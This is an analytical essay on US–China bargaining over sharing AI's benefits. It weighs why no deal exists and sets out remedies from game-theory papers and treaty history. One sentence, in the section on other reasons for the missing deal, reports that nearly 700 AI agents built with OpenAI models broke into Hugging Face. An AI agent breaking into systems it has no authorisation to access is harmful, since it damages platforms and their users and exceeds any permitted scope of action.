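Developing countries are hearing more about sharing the benefits of AI. In July 2026, Xi offered to help them strengthen their AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed that the BRICS group of emerging economies set up an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025.

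China also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, as its Foreign Ministry repeated in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In 2025, the UN created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. The fund would be a small form of benefit sharing, equal to less than 3% of the $110 billion that Wilkinson and colleagues report for one year of private AI investment in the United States.

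The UN can't make the leading countries contribute, and the United States voted against appointing the members of the scientific panel. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. This suggests that Washington would prefer to deal with countries one at a time. It rules out very little sharing, though, because a fund or a subsidy for cloud access need not regulate anyone.

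China's offers to developing countries reduce what the United States can gain by delaying deals with them. If a country can get free Chinese models and help with running them, it has a better alternative to a US deal, so the United States gets a smaller share of the gains from one. While the United States delays, China may also build the country's data centres and train its engineers. The United States therefore has some reason to reach deals with third countries quickly, even if it would gain by making China wait.

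### Other reasons for the missing deal

A leader may see nothing to gain from an agreement. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States needs little from other countries on AI because it can regulate its own companies. It might want their help with manufacturing, export controls or military bases, but it does not want them to do more about AI itself. Wilkinson and colleagues agree that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty.

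In the running example, this means there is no surplus. If the leader could get 80 alone and the lagging party 20, a deal worth 100 in total would add nothing, this year or next. Such a leader would turn down the same offers as a stalling one, but not because it was waiting for a better deal.

Leicht expects governments to make narrow deals in response to particular emergencies. Wilkinson and colleagues also think progress may have to wait for a crisis, and point to the nuclear safety rules that followed Chernobyl. The incident channel partly fits this pattern. In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Trump and Xi agreed on the channel that September. But they had already decided in May to hold talks, so the attack can't have been the only reason for the channel.

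Distrust is another possible explanation. A serious agreement would need inspection, and Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes. Leicht thinks both powers would lose too much from inspection, since each now guards its best models as strategic assets. In the running example, the surplus is 40, so if inspection exposed secrets worth 45 to the two sides together, a deal would leave them worse off, however patient or generous the leader was. The understanding on military AI avoids this loss by having no inspection, which also makes it easy to break.

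Governments may also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht gives the example of an American plan, since withdrawn, to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. He expected countries to fight hard over their tier if they understood the stakes, and was struck by how little they fought. Disagreement about AI's importance is no longer a good explanation for the two largest powers, whose presidents discussed AI at both of their autumn meetings in 2026. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". The explanation may still apply to smaller countries that could otherwise press the leader for better terms.

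Leicht also argues that negotiations take years, and that governments may change their minds about AI several times along the way. Work on the European Union's AI Act began as a technical exercise in market regulation. When AI became politically important, senior politicians reopened compromises that their officials had already reached. A government that has seen this happen might reasonably delay to work out its own interests rather than to let the other side weaken.

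Domestic politics also limits what Trump is able or willing to sign. He has said he is open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value. A binding treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Farm exports are a simpler subject than AI. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks a farm deal could help Trump after his party's losses in the midterm elections. AI may therefore get less attention than farm exports for reasons unrelated to the capability lead.

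Finally, the two countries may want incompatible things. If each values AI mainly as a way to have more power than the other, they have little to share, because one side's gain is the other's loss. This could well be true of military AI, but it is probably too bleak for AI as a whole. Neither country benefits from an accidental cyberattack, and cheaper medicine in one does not hurt the other.

Leicht's historical example shows how a change in these conditions can produce a deal. At the end of the First World War, the United States was in a position to build a larger navy than Britain's. It could have kept building and bargained later, but in 1922 it signed a treaty that allowed the two countries equal battleship fleets. It signed because it did not much want the advantage that waiting would have brought. According to Leicht, Britain could no longer afford the race and the Americans had little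 need for more ships. Congress was also reluctant to pay for them.

### What evidence would settle it?

Each explanation implies a different way for the delay to end:

| Explanation | What should bring a deal closer | What fits it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | News that the American lead has stopped growing | The lead-first essays, and officials who insist on staying ahead |
| No perceived need | A serious accident or attack | American opposition to global rules, and an incident channel agreed after the Hugging Face attack |
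| Distrust | A way to inspect AI projects without exposing secrets | An unwritten military understanding that nobody monitors |
| Domestic politics | A change of president or of the majority in Congress | Trump's worry about destroying economic value |
| No common interest | A change in what one side wants | Chip restrictions that continue alongside the talks |

These explanations are compatible, and most of the evidence fits more than one of them. Officials who insist on staying ahead may want better terms from China later, or they may never want an agreement. Based on what both governments have done up to late November 2026, it seems more likely that they distrust each other and see no need for an agreement than that they are stalling. Neither has publicly proposed a benefit-sharing agreement that the other could postpone, and no American official has described the terms on which the United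 States would eventually share.

China may have its own reasons to wait. If, as McGuire says, China believes it can catch up, both sides may expect to gain by waiting. The low demand for H200 chips could mean that the Chinese government is content to accept a weaker position now while it builds its own supply, but it could equally mean that the government doesn't trust American suppliers.

China could test whether Washington is stalling by offering a binding deal today on the terms Washington could expect after another year of progress, such as the 72.5–27.5 split in the running example. If Washington were only stalling, it should accept, because it would have no reason to wait. If it refused, distrust or a lack of interest would be a better explanation than stalling.

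The kind of benefits that a leader refuses to share could also help show why it is refusing. A distrustful leader should be more willing to offer cloud access, which it can switch off, than chips or technical knowledge. A stalling leader might agree to share any of these for a year but refuse to fix the shares for a decade. A leader that sees no need for a deal would refuse to share all of them, unless it wanted something outside AI in return.

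Researchers can also compare a leader's demands over time. If the leader is stalling, its demands should increase when it pulls ahead and soften when a rival releases a strong model. If its legislature is holding it back, its demands should stay much the same until an election, then change. Internal documents would be better evidence, especially a forecast comparing the terms available now with those expected in a few years. Governments keep these documents secret, but companies may have to disclose theirs in lawsuits or legislative inquiries, so the first clear evidence of stalling could concern a company rather than a government.

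## What would make an early agreement better than waiting?

Negotiators can change the terms or timing of a deal so that both sides gain by signing early. The right change depends on the cause of the delay. For example, compensating the leader for its future strength does not help if the lagging party expects the leader to break the agreement.

| Remedy | Cause of delay it addresses | Main weakness |
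|---|---|---|
| Shares that rise on an agreed schedule | The leader expects better terms later | The lead may not grow as the schedule assumes |
| Shares that depend on how the lead develops | Each side thinks time favours it | Both sides must trust the same measure of the lead |
| A fixed reference date, or a standstill during talks | Growth during the talks earns better terms | The leader gives up the advantage it was waiting for |
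| Limits on the sources of power | The lagging party expects the leader to reopen the deal | The same chips produce both power and benefits |
| Signing before anyone knows who will lead | A clear leader gains by waiting | The chance soon passes |
| Transfers that are hard to reverse | The lagging party doubts the leader's promises | The recipient can keep the transfer and go on racing |
| Sharing technology step by step | A leader that is far ahead has no reason to keep paying | It may work only while the gap is neither too small nor too large |

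### Shares that rise on a schedule

A leader holding out for next year's terms may sign now if the deal already includes them. In the yearly version of the running example, the two sides could split the annual 100 by 60–40 this year and 75–25 from next year on. With all future years counted at a δ of 0.9, each side would be 20 better off than if they waited a year.

A permanent 73.5–26.5 split is worth the same to both parties as the schedule, but the leader could gain 1.5 a year by reopening the split next year. The leader would gain nothing by reopening the schedule, because new talks would get it no more than the 75 it would already receive. The lagging party therefore has less need to trust the leader under the schedule.

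But the schedule relies on a forecast. If the leader's fallback turns out to be 70 next year instead of 60, new talks would give it 80, so it would still have a reason to reopen the deal. If the lead stops growing, the lagging party will want to go back to receiving 40. The schedule also fails if the deal itself shifts power, for example by requiring the lagging party to halt its AI programme.

Voters may dislike a deal that cuts their country's share from 40% to 25%. The deal would be easier to defend if the total were growing, since 25% of 160 equals 40% of 100.

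### Shares that depend on how the lead develops

A fixed schedule cannot satisfy both parties when each is optimistic about what it would get by waiting. For example, the leader might expect 75 a year from next year on, while the lagging party expects to close the gap and get 60. By their own estimates, waiting is worth a total of 1,275 to them, while the deal is worth only 1,000.

The two sides can still sign today if next year's shares depend on how the lead changes. The contract could set a split of 60–40 this year, then 75–25 if the lead has grown or 40–60 if the gap has closed. From next year on, each side expects the same share as it would from waiting. This year they have 100 to share instead of fallbacks of 40 and 20, so each is 20 better off.

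*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies contracts like this between parties with different beliefs. In its example, Alice and Bob will share a cake they have not yet seen. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If they agree to split it whatever its colour, each gets 20. If they instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

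The general rule applies to an agent that acts for both parties, such as a jointly owned AI system. The agent starts with a weight for each party's interests, then multiplies each weight by the probability that party had given to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 9 to 1, and the agent gives Alice the whole cake. If each had been only 60% sure, the weights would be 3 to 2 and the agent would still split the cake, because two halves are worth more in total than one whole.

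Critch and Russell prove that unless an agent shifts its weights in this way, some other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. They hope such designs would make joint ownership of a powerful AI system more attractive to two nations than racing to build their own.

They also see that the main difficulty is getting the loser to honour the contract. The 75–25 and 40–60 splits avoid this problem because they match what each side could get from new talks. A contract that gave the winner 95 would appeal even more to two confident governments, but the loser would have a strong reason to break it. The difficulty of enforcement therefore limits how much two rival states can bet.

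The two sides also need a measure of the lead that both accept. Estimates of the American lead over China differ considerably depending on whether they use the lag in months, chatbot scores or computing power. Whatever measure the sides choose, each can get a bigger share by improving its score, so the agreement would again reward racing. A leader with secret models also knows more about its prospects than the lagging party does. Critch and Russell assume that each party knows the other's beliefs and has already taken them into account, but without that knowledge, a lagging party should be wary of a bet that the leader is keen to offer.

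### A fixed reference date or a standstill

Basing the shares on each side's capabilities at a past date would give both sides less reason to stall or race, because growth during the talks would not affect the terms. In the original one-off version of the running example, a deal based on this year's fallbacks gives the leader 60 whenever it signs. Waiting a year would be worth only 54 to the leader, and neither side would gain by spending 4 on a better fallback.

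The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 similarly measured most rich countries' emissions cuts against 1990 levels, so a country could not raise its baseline by polluting more during the talks. Growth could still affect the terms, because a country could cite its higher emissions to argue for an easier target.

A standstill goes further by stopping the growth. If neither side adds computing power or trains larger models during the talks, their fallbacks stay at 40 and 20, and the leader still gets 60 if it waits until next year. A standstill also removes the lagging party's fear that it will be weaker by the time the talks end.

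The leader has a reason to refuse both restrictions: waiting without them is worth 67.5 to it, so it would give up 7.5 by agreeing to negotiate on this basis. It might accept a reference date if the formula also gave it a premium of at least 7.5. It would be harder to persuade the leader to accept a standstill, because it would also lose whatever the new models would have earned, and the lagging party could then prolong the talks to keep the standstill in place. An expiry date would limit that risk, but as the date approached the leader might prefer to wait for the standstill to end.

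A standstill also requires monitoring. A reference date requires less, because the sides only have to establish what each had on one past day, but a leader with unreleased models could still dispute the findings.

### Limiting the sources of power

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state that frightens its rival does not give up some of its future strength. In Fearon's model of preventive war, the states bargain only over what they want, such as territory. Chadefaux lets them also bargain over the military resources that determine who would win a war in the next period.

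With this one change, war never happens in the model, however large or fast the shift in power would have been. The rising state hands over or destroys enough resources now that it will be too weak to demand more later, so the declining state does not have to trust a promise.

Suppose the leader in the running example signs the permanent 73.5–26.5 deal and agrees to limit its computing power so that its fallback rises to 57 instead of 60. New talks would then give it 57 + 16.5 = 73.5, which it already has. If the lagging party halts its own programme and its fallback drops to 0, the leader would have to limit its fallback to 47 for new talks to give it the same 73.5.

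States have made bargains of this kind, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits required the signatories to destroy 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Leicht stresses that the Americans had little need for more ships, while Chadefaux emphasises that their growing fleet was alarming Britain. Both could be right, since a country gives up power more easily when it values that power less.

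The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 is perhaps a better model for AI. It put French and German coal and steel, which both countries would need for another war, under a common High Authority, without trying to prevent the German recovery that France feared. The Authority could fine members but had no force of its own. It mainly protected France by giving it early warning if Germany began to rearm. A joint body that monitored the largest data centres could provide similar early warning for AI.

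Chadefaux argues that such bargains are more common than they appear, because states often avoid growing in ways that would alarm their neighbours and so never need a treaty. This is plausible but hard to test, since such restraint leaves few records.

He also explains when the remedy fails:

- **Some capabilities are hard to give up.** A state cannot hand back experience or knowledge. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because knowledge is of little use without material resources. AI fits this argument fairly well, since researchers need chips to train a frontier model, but better methods can reduce how many they need.
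- **Some capabilities come all at once.** A state either has its first nuclear weapon or does not. If an AI breakthrough works in the same way, the leader can offer only too much restraint or too little.
- **Power and benefits can come from the same source.** A country can destroy a battleship without becoming poorer, but the chips that make an AI leader powerful also run its economy. China, in Chadefaux's example, might not slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours.
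- **Other rivals are watching.** A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival also weakens itself against the rest. The more rivals it has, the more each concession costs.
- **Domestic politics can make restraint dangerous.** In 1930, an attacker tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a naval agreement that many on the right considered a betrayal. A new government may also abandon the limits.

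The third problem, unequal patience, is probably the most serious for AI. Chadefaux shows that Fearon's result, in which small enough concessions never lead to war, depends on both states valuing the future equally. If the rising state is much less patient than the declining one, it will not make a large sacrifice now for peace later. He suggests that the most dangerous pair is a rising democracy and a declining autocracy, because democratic leaders tend to be less patient, but he admits that a government's patience is hard to observe.

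### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

A party that does not know whether it will lead has less to gain by waiting. Suppose two evenly matched parties have 100 to divide and expect one of them to pull ahead next year, after which the leader would get 75 and the other 25. If each has an even chance of leading, waiting brings each of them 50 on average, which is worth 45 today at a 10% annual discount. Both would do better to split the 100 equally now.

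Both sides will still sign early if they are slightly optimistic, as long as each puts its own chance of becoming the leader below about 61%. If both are more confident than that, they will wait, as in Yildiz's models of optimistic bargaining.

Under the Windfall Clause, AI companies would sign a binding contract to donate extraordinary profits before any of them had made any. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Windfall Clause* that people will make better decisions about sharing while economic conditions are "calm" than when a few are very rich and others resent it.

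In their illustrative version, the amount depends on a company's yearly profits as a share of world output:

| Part of the profits, as a share of world output | Portion the company donates |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The rates work like income tax brackets, so a company never ends up poorer by earning more. A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of those profits. In 2018, Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Only Saudi Aramco would have owed anything that year.

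The promise costs a company very little early on. In an earlier paper of the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it succeeded, it would owe $488 billion a year. They put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. Their stated assumptions seem to imply a figure closer to $1 billion, but either is small compared with the possible payments.

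Companies also have a legal reason to sign early. American directors have to act in their company's interests, and courts judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. A board can therefore justify promising a large sum that the company will probably never owe, but would find it much harder to justify giving away the same sum once the profits had arrived. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options were reasonable pay for the head of a small company, but by 2013 he had made more than $5.3 billion from them.

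People may also be more generous before they know they have won. *Ex-ante Commitments to "Give if you Win" Exceed Donations After a Win?* (2018) reports five experiments in which 1,363 people could donate from small lottery winnings. They were 23% more likely to commit to a donation if the researchers asked before the draw. Small lottery winnings are a poor guide to how a company would behave with trillions of dollars, but the result weakly favours an early agreement.

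The Clause might also make companies race less. In the model of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), signatories compete for a smaller prize because the winner has to give part of it away. The effect depends on where the money goes, since a company that dislikes the chosen causes loses more by donating. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues instead that the Clause would mostly increase the power of companies' managers and could make racing worse.

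An early agreement works only if the eventual winner pays. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to make small payments well before they earn a windfall, partly because this would make it harder for them to claim later that they never meant to be bound. They also warn that if the terms are too demanding, companies that did not sign would outcompete those that did. No court would enforce an equivalent promise between governments.

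This remedy is also available only briefly. American officials already expect their country to stay ahead of China, so the two governments have probably missed the chance to sign as equals. There may still be time to sign agreements before more specific questions are answered, such as which company will make the next breakthrough or which countries will lose the most jobs.

### Transfers that are hard to reverse

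A lagging party that doubts the leader's promises can ask for benefits that the leader cannot take back. Trained engineers and a data centre on the recipient's own soil are harder for the leader to take back than cloud access. Money already paid into an independently run fund is safer than a promise to pay every year.

Such a transfer moves the risk to the leader. In the earlier example, a lagging party that expected the leader to cut its share later needed 65 in the first year to halt its AI programme. If it takes the 65 and secretly continues the programme, its fallback next year is 10 instead of 0, so it gets 25 a year from then on instead of 20. The leader gets 35 this year and 75 a year afterwards, worth 710 in total, slightly less than the 715 it would have had by waiting.

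Paying for the shutdown in batches would reduce this risk, because neither side would ever have delivered much more than the other. Both sides would need to be able to check each step.

The parties could also give up control to someone else. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists four kinds of commitment device: reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware. Under delegation, a neutral body could hold the money and release it as each side complied. Under a hardware commitment, chips could stop working if their owner broke the rules. But the leader could pressure the neutral body, and a leader that designs the chips could leave itself a way around the restrictions.

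### Sharing technology to keep the threat alive

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader and a laggard can make a deal that needs no outside enforcement. In their proposal, the laggard stops trying to build the most powerful technology, and the leader shares some of its less advanced discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power peacefully and checks that they are not building bombs. The paper is marked as a preliminary draft, and its page on GovAI's website lists no journal version.

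The model has two states that accumulate knowledge of ordinary AI, one discovery at a time. Some discovery, nobody knows which, will turn out to be *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation and ends the race. The same steps repeat in every period until then:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
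3. Both states see what has happened. If the more advanced state has just made a discovery, there is a fixed chance that it is transformative AI.
4. The more advanced state decides how much of its knowledge to share. Shared knowledge causes no accidents, because the leader has already tested it.

Each discovery brings a benefit in every later period. If only one state has the discovery, it gets the whole benefit, and if both have it, each gets half. The state that reaches transformative AI first gets a further benefit in every later period, while the other suffers a loss.

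Without an agreement, the two states usually race, though under some conditions the laggard gives up once it is too far behind. Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them never changes. The leader does not share transformative AI itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the agreement ends and they race until one of them wins, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger.

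Under an early agreement, the leader gives up some of the profit from its older discoveries but is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard loses that race but gets a growing stock of technology for free, and both suffer fewer accidents.

### Why the gap has to be the right size

In Stafford and Trager's main example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, and each new discovery by the leading state has a 10% chance of being transformative. Both states cooperate if the leader is two discoveries ahead. The laggard defects if the lead is one discovery, and the leader defects if it is three or more.

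Solving the model with their numbers shows why. The last two columns give what each state gains by keeping the agreement instead of breaking it, measured in periods' worth of research costs:

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the agreement | Leader's gain from keeping the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

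A laggard only one step behind rejects the agreement because its chance of winning is too good to give up. At three steps behind, it would gladly accept, but the leader is so likely to win that it would lose more by sharing than by racing. For each discovery it shares, the leader gives up half the benefit in every later period. The agreement works only at a gap of two steps, where the laggard is weak enough to want it and strong enough that the leader will keep it. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

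Higher stakes can make the agreement easier to sustain. In a second example, losing the race is only a quarter as harmful. Whatever the size of the capability gap, the laggard would then accept the deal, but the leader would not keep it because it has too little to fear from a race.

The size of the benefits from ordinary AI also matters. If they are small, a laggard that is far behind stops racing because research isn't worth its cost, so the two states can avoid a race at large gaps with or without an agreement. A leader that is far ahead may also keep sharing if accidents are harmful enough, since sharing stops the laggard from causing any. If ordinary AI is very valuable, the temptation to defect is too strong for an agreement at any gap. The Goldilocks effect appears between these extremes.

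### Why cash promises fail

Stafford and Trager find that paying the laggard not to race sometimes works for the leader, even in cases where sharing technology does not. In other cases it fails because only the leader is learning, so the laggard falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes.

Eventually the laggard would be so far behind that it would not race even if the payments stopped, so the leader would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing again shortly before that point, while it still had a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap until there is no reason to begin paying. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off.

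A single large payment at the start fails for the opposite reason, since the laggard can take the money and race.

Sharing technology avoids both problems because the laggard keeps pace as the leader advances. In the main example, the laggard stays two steps behind, and its chance of winning a race stays at 24%. Its threat to race therefore never weakens, so the leader has the same reason to keep sharing in the tenth year as in the first. The agreement doesn't depend on a promise to keep sharing, which nobody would believe.

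Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could let the laggard use its AI through an online service without revealing how it works. Such access may be very useful, but it doesn't help the laggard re-enter the race, so it probably has the same weakness as cash. A leader would most like to share benefits that it can withdraw, but it may not be able to credibly promise those benefits for long.

### Can each side check that the other complies?

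The basic model lets both states see everything. Stafford and Trager also test two versions in which one of them cannot.

In one scenario, the laggard can do research in secret while it still receives technology. It cannot make full use of its discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose the secret research. The agreement holds under some conditions, for example if transformative AI is far off or if accidents are common or very harmful.

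In the second case, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader has to share one discovery at fixed intervals. This can work too, but the gap between them changes with the leader's luck. If the leader is unlucky for long enough, the laggard catches up and the leader has nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the agreement collapses even though neither side has broken it.

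Neither version makes both states blind at once, though the United States and China are closer to that position. The states would also have to agree on what counts as one discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

### The nuclear precedent

Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to forgoing weapons that the great powers would keep. From 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to promise the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

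Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in the nuclear non-proliferation deal. The superpowers made concessions because several countries could have built a bomb fairly soon, and most other countries accepted the deal because they were too far from having a bomb for building one to be the better choice. About 40 countries are capable of building nuclear weapons today, but only nine have them.

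The treaty only partly supports the model. Many countries also had an ally's nuclear protection, which gave them another reason not to build a bomb. The historian Dane Swango rejects the view that the treaty traded technology for restraint, noting that the United States also helped some countries that had not joined. Several studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. Shared technology preserved their option to build a bomb, as the model requires, but some of them used that option.

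### How waiting can close the window

In the main example, two states at a gap of two can make an agreement that holds without a court or an inspector. If they race instead, there is a 48% chance in each period that exactly one of them makes a discovery. That discovery either ends the race or changes the gap to one or three, and in each case the agreement is no longer possible. If the race continues, the agreement may become possible again if the other state makes the next discovery. But the model assumes that both states make discoveries equally fast. If the leader is faster, the gap is likely to keep growing and the agreement is likely to remain impossible.

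Waiting can also help. If the gap is only one, the laggard will not sign until it has fallen further behind. A leader with a small lead might therefore be right to wait a little, but it does not know exactly when a deal is possible. If it waits too long, even a generous offer will not secure a deal, because the laggard would welcome the offer but have no reason to believe it.

Aschenbrenner's plan to get far ahead first and share afterwards is flawed because the United States would then have no need to keep its side of the bargain, even though China might have no better choice than to accept it. Export controls that widen the gap may improve the terms Washington can demand later while making its own promises less credible.
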